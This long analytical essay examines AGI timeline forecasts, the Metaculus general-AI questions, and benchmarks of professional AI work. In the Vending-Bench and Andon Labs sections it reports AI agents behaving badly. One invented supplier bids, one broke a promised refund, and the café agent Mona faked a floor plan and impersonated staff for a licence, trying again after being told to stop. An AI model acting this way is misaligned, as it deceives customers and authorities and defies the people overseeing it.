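METR's report of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic then changed the forecasts more than any of these arguments. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The December 2025 revision had pushed the dates back largely by lowering its estimate of this kind of early speed-up.

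The authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
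| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is again weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date is less reliable still, because it comes from the few simulated futures that match an event the model gave less than a 4% chance. Since that event happened, the model may simply be wrong, and those futures may be wrong about what comes next. The modelers looked for the mistake but couldn't identify it with confidence. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR said it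 wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. At 1.3x, AI's share of the acceleration would be a speed-up of only about 1.2x.

Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind about what they implied. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that much of the acceleration may come from computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but had not ruled out experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. He calculates that if Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend implies, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI.

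He also doubts the speed-ups that staff report, which reached 12x in informal Slack polls at Anthropic in October. By his calculation, if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The calculation fits a rule in which speed grows with the square root of headcount, so a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli converts that answer into a speed-up of about 1.3x.

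But OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3x leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli's two causes also don't fully explain METR's result. He estimates that a staff speed-up of about 1.3x would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Combined with the 1.24x from extra computing, that gives about 1.4x, while METR's main estimate is 1.9x. He does expect AI's true contribution to be somewhat larger than the survey implies.

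Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two. He thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that much of this change should have come months before METR's report, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing similar progress.

### From AI research to everything else

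Tadepalli's other main objection is about what happens after AI research is automated. METR's evidence concerns AI research, and people who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI will become very good at that. They expect progress on other kinds of work to stall because AI companies lack the data for it, so a faster pace at Anthropic doesn't show they are wrong.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the self-improvement loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence that the first step works, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in useful labour. The roughly twofold acceleration also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block the second step almost immediately,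 though the shortage could still appear later. Davidson therefore moved his date for automated AI research much earlier, but became only moderately more confident that superintelligence would follow.

In one variant of the AI Futures Model, slower improvement in a skill that is hard to test delays the predicted date by 20 months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents this variant, which separates two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale, which researchers can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether a better score means a more useful AI, which can take a long time to learn from real-world use. In the original model, AI's research judgement improves by three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace of progress. If both kinds improve at that rate, the variant predicts top-expert-dominating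 AI in June 2027. If the second kind improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029.

The half is assumed, not measured, so 2029 is no better established than 2027. But readers of benchmark scores have to make this same judgement, and the models METR tested in November were bad at a related task, designing useful AI evaluations.

Naam found a gap between METR's trend and work inside AI companies, and the gap is even wider for the original *AI 2027* scenario. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months, task lengths would take 27 months to grow by a factor of 111.

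## The Metaculus general AI questions: tests that must be passed in full

The AI Futures Project picks one level of ability and estimates when AI will reach it. Two long-running questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, instead list four tests each and ask when a single AI system will pass all four, with no credit for passing only three.

### What a system has to pass

In January 2020, a user called Anthony posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). In August, Barnett posted a harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020).

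| Question | Test | Passed by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass as human in a typed conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots | No accepted pass |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd questions, which ask what a word like "it" refers to | Probably |
| Weakly general | Beat 75% of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Almost certainly |
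| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted pass |
| General | Pass as human for two hours, using text, images and audio, while judges ask questions meant to expose the machine | No accepted pass |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions | No accepted pass |
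| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Yes |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt | Probably |

The written exams are the easy part of the test, since a Google model reached gold-medal standard in 2025 on olympiad problems much harder than the SAT. Metaculus resolved a separate question on MMLU, isinlor's (2020) *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields*, with a date of 20 June 2025. Models that can finish a week of programming should also be able to solve interview problems, unless the problems are faulty. Over a third of FrontierMath's problems had errors, and if more than a tenth of the interview problems had faulty checks, no system could reach 90%.

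The Turing tests, in which judges try to tell an AI from a person, are harder. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the prize is the hardest part of the weak question because it is the only adversarial part. Developers can train a model for a fixed exam, but a judge can keep changing the questions until the model fails. As of August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still listed as pending a prediction that AI would pass a Turing test by 2029.

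Anthony had asked about Montezuma's Revenge in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017). When forecasting closed in August 2018, the estimate was June 2019, but the question was still unresolved in November 2025. Unlike on FrontierMath, forecasters expected success at least six years too early. The delay may have little to do with ability, since someone still has to run the test and publish the result. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 using fewer moves than people, so it might well learn this one, although an Atari game keeps running while the player thinks.

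### Still open, with one rule changed

The general question was still open in early December 2026. Metaculus last published a forecast for the weak question in the second half of that year, when it was also open.

The general question can be resolved by a demonstration, by a developer's credible statement that an existing system could pass all four tests, or by a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is then the day somebody first described the system in public, so the answer could be a date that has already passed.

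OpenAI's remarks at the Astra launch don't count as such a statement. Fried reported that Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but Brockman made no claim about building model cars or passing a two-hour interrogation.

Metaculus has relaxed its MMLU requirement. An older version of the rules, preserved in a copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required a system to score at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as 90% on average. The 75% minimum had been removed by February 2026, according to the text stored in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. A system that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 40% in law would average just over 90%, so it would now meet a requirement it would previously have failed. The change probably has little effect on when the question resolves, because MMLU was no longer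 the obstacle.

### Two years away for eighteen months

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one estimate, which has moved a good deal:

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
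| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The estimated date for weakly general AI had moved up by decades long before the first row of the table. The Decoder once reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020. The question had still not resolved when that month ended.

Metaculus forecasters put weakly general AI two years away in December 2024, and still put it two years away in June 2026. During those eighteen months, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 87%, and many other benchmark scores rose steeply. If the forecasters had taken these scores as strong evidence about the remaining tests, their estimate of the time left should have fallen.

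They may have been right not to. No one will enter a chatbot in a Turing test just because it got better at mathematics, and an AI company has little reason to sell a model that pretends to be human. A forecast for this question therefore partly predicts what people will bother to demonstrate, and anyone who quotes it as the date of "weak AGI" leaves that out.

The estimates moved earlier in the second half of 2026. Metaculus forecasters moved their estimate for weakly general AI about nine months earlier than it had been in June. By December, their estimate for general AI was back at April 2030, the same month they had forecast in February 2025, after moving more than three years later in between.

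### The hardest test sets the date

A system meets a pass-every-part target on the day it passes its last test. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates of the four passes, the target date is

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

The chance of passing all the tests by a given year can't be higher than the chance of passing the least likely one by then. How much lower it is depends on how strongly passing one test is correlated with passing the others.

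Suppose AI has an 80% chance of passing each test by 2030. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one underlying ability determines all four results, the chance stays at 80%. For a case in between, suppose there is a 70% chance that AI progress is fast and a 30% chance that it is slow. AI has a 95% chance of passing each test if progress is fast and a 45% chance if it is slow. Its chance of passing any one test is still 80%.

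| How the tests are linked | Chance of passing all four | Chance of passing the fourth, given the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 80% |
| Partly linked through the pace of progress | 58% | 93% |
| Perfectly linked | 80% | 100% |

The last column shows how strongly three passes count as evidence that a system will pass the fourth test. They make a fourth pass more likely if success on the tests has a shared cause, but not if the tests are independent. People who hold the progress reading expect a strong link between the tests, and those who hold the narrow-skill reading expect a weak one, so they can reasonably forecast different dates from the same three passes.

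When one test is much harder than the others, it hardly matters whether results on the tests are correlated. If the chance of passing is 95% on each of three tests and 30% on the fourth, the chance of passing all four is 26% if the tests are independent and at most 30% otherwise. Raising the three easy tests to 100% adds at most four points, while doubling the chance on the hard one raises the independent figure from 26% to 51%. Both Metaculus questions seem closer to this case, since AI systems can probably already pass the exams and the remaining tests involve judges, games or robots. Further gains in exam scores should therefore barely change the expected date of a full pass.

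Metaculus's median forecast of April 2030 for general AI implies at least a 50% chance that AI will pass each of the four tests by then. If the tests were independent and equally hard, the chance for each would have to be about 84%.

### One system for everything

Both questions require a single "unified" system. For the general question, the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning in the exam or name objects while it builds the car. The rules exclude a system that is merely "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for such tasks.

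Without this clause, passing the tests would be weak evidence of generality, because a robot that builds model cars and a program that answers exam questions could be two separate specialised machines. If one system can do both, and nobody trained it specially for either, it can probably do many things that aren't on the list. In terms of the table above, the clause is meant to make the tests share a cause. But a developer could still meet it by training one large model on all four tasks, even if that model had little general ability. A trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave this clause, along with Montezuma's Revenge, as a reason for betting against.

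It is also hard to say what counts as one system. Anthropic has tested how well general models supervise a separate model that turns camera images into robot movements. The robot model lost most of its usefulness when earlier general models supervised it, but it keeps most of it under the best current ones. The strongest general models already help with tasks that the robot model can't do alone. Such a pair might one day build the Ferrari while the general model explained each step. The pair would satisfy the examples in the rules, but one of its two sub-systems would be specialised. Human beings have specialised parts too, so having them can't be the whole objection to such a pair.

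### Other targets, other dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, defined AGI by performance at work in its April and May 2026 survey. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

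| Target | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | State of AI Report | 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | September 2027 |
| General AI | Metaculus | April 2030 |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | LEAP superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | LEAP experts | 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasts in the last two rows assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance. The experts' 50% chance by 2050 therefore falls to only about 40% without that assumption. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, or 60% overall, so their overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

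LEAP's definition combines an average with a pass-every-part rule. AI can fail a tenth of the tasks within an occupation, but it must meet that standard in every occupation. If there were 300 occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, it would have only a 5% chance of meeting it in all of them. Real occupations overlap a great deal, so the rule lowers the odds much less than this, but a single occupation where AI falls short could still delay the date. The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, so their late AGI date evidently doesn't come from expecting benchmark progress to stall.

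A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't require meeting it on every task. The institute would get clearer forecasts if it used one definition.

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the opposite problem. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year is just "AGI 2027", with no conditions that graders could check next year. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report grades its own predictions publicly and insists on judging them by all their conditions, not just the easiest one. By this standard, two of last year's ten were right, five partly right and three wrong. A prediction about AI shopping agents failed because the agents didn't reach the share of online sales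 it specified. Jason Lee allows that leaving "AGI" undefined may be honest, since the choice of definition largely determines the answer, but without a definition the year is uninformative too.

The fairest way to judge how much of the 23-year spread comes from the targets is to compare the two Metaculus questions, because forecasters on one platform answered both. On the same day in the second half of 2026, their estimates were 38 months apart. The gap between Metaculus's general AI and LEAP's AGI is about 20 years, but the forecasters differ as well as the targets. Meeting one of these targets also doesn't guarantee meeting the other. An AI could meet LEAP's definition of AGI without being able to build a model car, or pass the four Metaculus tests but cost too much to replace an accountant.

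AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the full automation of occupations to come 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes this even larger gap to "definitional choice alone", but it is doubtful that the two targets differ. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation. Much of the gap may therefore come from how researchers react to the wording, which would be a worse problem than a difference in definitions for anyone who relies on their dates.

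### Easy questions, answered every time

The same arithmetic applies inside a single benchmark. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often AI fails at easy tasks in general.

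The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter score gives credit for a group only if the model answers all four variants correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. On that score, the five averaged 86%.

Their published results make it possible to see how far errors are linked:

| Model | Single try | All 16 right, if every answer were independent | All 16 right, if only the four variants were independent | All 16 right, actual |
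|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

Results on repeated attempts at the same question are strongly correlated. GPT-6.2 Astra fails about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time and gets almost all the others right every time, so it does far better than 70%. Results on variants of a question are barely correlated, which is more surprising. Among the 12 best models, most groups of four variants with any failures have them on only one variant, whereas a model that lacked an ability should fail all four variants of a question that needs it.

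This counts against a simple version of the missing-ability reading, but 73% of wrong answers are errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning does little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only three on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Models seem to have a perceptual ability that works on most pictures but fails on particular ones. That ability is improving quickly, with the strict score on vision rising from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

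People might not meet the strict score's standard, even though it sounds like a human one. Individual testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them to repeat questions or try the variants. If errors were independent, someone at that level would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors are probably linked too, so the real figure would be higher, but nobody has measured it.

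An average score can make two systems look closer than they are in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score. The 6.6-point gap is the better guide to how much extra work the weaker model causes if a person checks every answer, but the 29.4-point gap is more useful if software acts on the answers unchecked and one mistake ruins the job.

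In a Turing test, many good answers often can't make up for one absurd one. The judges in Metaculus's general question may send images and try to elicit such an answer. Suppose a judge asks 60 questions designed to do this, and one absurd mistake gives the machine away. If errors are independent, a system that is right 97.8% of the time would survive 26% of these tests, and one that is right 99.9% of the time would survive 94%. People make mistakes too, which makes some of a machine's mistakes less revealing, but they make different ones. Across 19 categories of question, Kelly and colleagues found that the categories harder for people tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. A judge could therefore learn more from which questions a player gets wrong than from how many.

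## Tests of professional work: single tasks, whole projects and small businesses

LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Several tests now measure professional work directly, but their results seem to conflict. In mid-2026, graders on one test preferred human experts' work to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. On another, the model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

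The table runs from the tidiest test to the most realistic:

| Test | Work | Grading | Human comparison | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single, well-described tasks | People in 2025, AI in 2026 | Experts' own work | Human work preferred under 5% of the time (July 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | People | The freelancer's own work | 2.5% of projects acceptable (October 2025) |
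| AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long office projects | Checklists, and comparisons between AIs | None | 3% of tasks met every criterion (June 2026) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated year in business | Final bank balance | Estimate of $63,000 | $11,182 (August 2026) |
| Andon Labs' shop and café | Real businesses | Real money | None | Shop losing money (September 2026), café still not profitable (November 2026) |

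### Single tasks with clear instructions

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A grader compares the AI's work with the expert's and picks the better one.

When the test came out in September 2025, the best models beat the experts about 40% of the time, according to Wiblin. By July 2026, the experts' work won less than 5% of comparisons with Fable 5. But people graded the first comparisons and AI models graded the later ones. Wiblin thinks a human panel might rate the AI's work lower, but he is still confident that it has improved a lot, because less than a year earlier the AI graders also preferred the experts' work. Even if people reversed half of the verdicts in Fable 5's favour, it would still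 win nearly half the comparisons.

A more serious limitation is that someone has already decided what needs doing and described it, which workers in most jobs also have to do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when the task came with more context, which suggests that preparing a task well is a real part of the work.

### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The average project had taken the freelancer almost 29 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The freelancers score 100% because their work sets the standard.

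That result came only a month after the best models won about 40% of comparisons on GDPval, so the gap between performance on single tasks and on whole projects was already large in 2025. The models behind that result are now more than a year old.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built the newer AA-Briefcase around four simulated office projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks in all. The AI has to find what it needs in thousands of emails, Slack messages, meeting transcripts and data files, some of which contradict each other. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came first but satisfied every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Weaker models tended to miss files or hand in something unusable. When stronger models failed, it was more often because they overlooked a requirement, sometimes one hidden across several files.

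AA-Briefcase tests whether models can find and combine scattered information, but not whether they can stay on course for a month, because they do each task in a separate run and can't see their earlier submissions. Wiblin therefore overstates the test by describing it as a full month of work.

By early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the updated ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with 1,811 points. Claude Opus 5, released two months before it, had 1,653. The points are based partly on Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor beats another. In an ordinary Elo system, a 158-point lead would mean that graders prefer Sonnet 5.5's work 71% of the time. But Elo ratings have no maximum, and the ranking includes no people. The lead therefore shows that models are improving, but not how close they are to a professional or how many tasks they now complete in full.

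### One piece of work, three scores

Suppose a client has 20 criteria for a report. An AI has a 90% chance of meeting each one, a human professional has an 85% chance, and all the chances are independent. The AI's chance of meeting all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The same work gets three very different scores:

| Scoring rule | AI | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 90% | 85% |
| Preferred by a grader who counts criteria, with ties split evenly | 68% | 32% |
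| All criteria met | 12% | 4% |

The AI in this example fails 88% of the time, and the professional fails 96% of the time. A headline giving only the AI's failure rate would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the AI is better than the professional. Artificial Analysis published no human score for AA-Briefcase, so we don't know how a good employee's score would compare with Fable 5's 3%.

The strict rule also makes steady progress look sudden. Raising the AI's chance on each criterion from 80% to 90% lifts its chance of full success from 1% to 12%, and raising it to 99% lifts the chance of full success to 82%. A low score under this rule is therefore a poor guide to how long the score will stay low. As with the Metaculus tests, linked errors would raise the chance of full success. With a 90% chance on each criterion, they could raise it from 12% to as much as 90%.

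Strict scoring only partly explains Fable 5's 3%. The top group of models on AA-Briefcase passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the task description, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. These models failed roughly half of the individual checks, so the tasks themselves were hard for them.

A different scoring rule can even reverse a ranking. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives two scores for 30 programming tasks. In November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 40.0% of them, and its attempts were 80.9% complete on average. In September, GPT-6 Astra passed only 28.0%, but its attempts were 82.2% complete on average. If a passed task counts as fully complete, Astra's failed attempts were about 75% complete and Sonnet 5.5's about 68%. With so few tasks, neither lead is secure, but average completion would matter more to a company that finishes the work by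 hand, and the pass rate to one that uses it unchecked.

Some tests are stricter still. In AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test from Artificial Analysis, a model gets credit for a task only if it answers correctly on all five attempts. In the firm's version of a legal test, even a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication.

### Code that passes its tests

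Whether AI-written code counts as a success depends heavily on who or what grades it. An automatic test checks whether the code does what it should. A maintainer, who is responsible for the project, also cares whether the code is documented, easy to read and consistent with the rest of the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 changes that AI agents had written for large open-source projects. Reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each change good enough to merge into the project. None of the changes that had passed the automatic tests was ready to use. Reviewers estimated that these would need 26 minutes of work on average, and at least 15 minutes each.

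In a larger study in March, METR (2026) asked maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes that had passed the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. According to LeadDev, the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the changes, depending on the model.

METR doesn't consider this a fixed limit, because it thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the style and quality problems. It also notes that the AI had one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after comments. Both points seem right, and they narrow the finding. An automatic score overstates what an agent can deliver by itself, but the remaining work may be small. If a change would have taken a person all day, spending twenty-six minutes on repairs still saves most of that time, though a company needs someone who can make them.

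Newer tests, such as FrontierCode 2.0 from the coding company Cognition, grade code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

### A simulated vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, the start-up Andon Labs gives an AI $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The AI chooses products, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It must also handle late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

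| Player | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Good human strategy (estimate) | About $63,000 |

The first three figures come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and the fourth from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic describes the Opus 5 run as competitive, so the fourth figure may come from a version of the test with rival machines and may not be strictly comparable with the other three.

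The $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could make, at $206 a day for 302 days, and no person earned it. According to Wiblin, the best approach is rather strange and involves bargaining suppliers down until the stock is almost free, then selling only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. The models fail to work out how to win the game, which is a real weakness. But a typical person might not find this strategy either, so Opus 5's 18% of the estimate isn't 18% of ordinary human performance.

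The trend depends heavily on the starting point. From Gemini 3 in late 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026, the best balance doubled in about eight months. At that pace, it would reach $63,000 in spring 2028. On Wiblin's rougher figures, a rise from $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, it would get there in spring 2027.

Models can also raise their score by being dishonest. Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, and Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a much lower score for Opus 4.8 than for earlier Opus models, but no instances of the deception or power-seeking observed in them. At least part of the drop probably came from better behaviour, but a forecaster who saw only the balance might conclude that Anthropic's models had become worse at business.

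Results from a real machine look better. Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office in 2025, and a year later its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He has an interest in the project's success, and AI researchers are forgiving customers. Wall Street Journal reporters had also bankrupted another AI-run machine in 2025 by persuading it to give away its stock. Still, if Petersson is even roughly right, the simulation exaggerates how far AI trails humans at running a real vending machine.

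### A real shop and a real café

Agents in the AI Village, a project that gives models real-world goals, have raised $2,000 for charity and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Wiblin calls the record thin and says the agents spend too much time planning. Andon Labs has put AI in charge of two businesses that opened in April 2026, with people doing the physical work. Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, manages a shop in San Francisco, and Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm.

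Both agents did much of the setup. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. Wiblin's main conclusion is that the businesses exist and more or less function.

Neither makes money:

| Business | When | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| Café | May | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget spent |
| Café | By early July | $10,378 in sales, about $2,000 left in the bank |
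| Café | November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |
| Shop | Early July | $64,000 left of $94,000 |
| Shop | September | $60,000 left of $100,000 |

The café's first figures, reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), imply sales of about $200 a day in the first four weeks. With fewer than ten purchases a day, customers would have to spend over $20 each to match that, so trade has evidently fallen. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

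The shop's losses seem to have fallen from about $10,000 a month to $2,000. But the July and September figures come from different reports, which give different starting sums and may not count the same costs. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, and Luna mistook the order for a lollipop.

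Several of the failures involve memory. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it missed the deadline for ordering bread. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explained that once old orders drop out of the text the model can take in, it forgets having made them. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). GPT-5's zero for memory storage in the AGI score evidently corresponds to a real handicap at work, which notes and long inputs haven't fully made up for in these two businesses.

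Some failures don't fit that explanation. Mona invented a floor plan for the seating application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Wiblin thinks Luna's main weakness is that it gives almost no thought to strategy.

The losses are weaker evidence than the anecdotes. Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people also fail within a few years, and that San Francisco rents account for most of the shop's losses. Andon Labs has no second shop with a human manager, the same budget and a similar location to compare it with. It is also unclear how the AI and the staff divide the work. A clerk at the shop told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, although he also called Luna a "decent manager". It would therefore be hard to attribute either a profit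 or a loss entirely to the AI.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents on work that its own researchers need done. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

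Serving code had the lowest success rate in that range, even though programmers can test it for speed and correct output. AI therefore doesn't succeed at every task whose result a computer can check. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, which may matter more than how easily someone can test it.

An earlier OpenAI report, from September, counted tasks as successes even when a human had intervened. According to Fortune (2026), this was true of more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The Rundown AI adds that the report's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the true success rates were lower than the charts showed. The November figure of 46% counts only unaided successes, so it is a better measure of whether agents could work alone.

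### A lasting gap or a delay?

Both sides of the dispute accept that AI does worse on messy work, which has vague goals, scattered information and no clear test of success, but they differ on whether that gap will close.

Those who expect a lasting gap extend the argument that mathematics is a special case. They argue that messy work gives developers little of the quick feedback that made training on mathematics and programming so effective. Wiblin considers this the strongest argument against early AGI, and expects progress on such work to start from a lower level and be slower. METR's November tests fit this view, because models that could finish a week of programming designed useless AI evaluations.

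The other view is that progress on messy work follows the same path, but later. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many people thought AI agents needed a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Two months later, agents became useful for substantial projects without one. He attributes this to larger models and more reinforcement learning, which made mistakes at each step rarer until long chains of steps began to succeed. The 20-criteria example works the same way. If messy tasks are mostly longer chains with more hidden requirements, agents should eventually complete them too as the error rate falls further.

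The two views differ on how fast AI improves at each kind of work. Suppose AI's ability at messy work has to double five times, a 32-fold increase, to reach its present level on tidy work. If both abilities double every four months, messy work is always 20 months behind. If ability at messy work doubles only every eight months while ability at tidy work still doubles every four, messy work takes 40 months to reach today's level on tidy work, and by then the gap has grown from 32-fold to about 1,000-fold.

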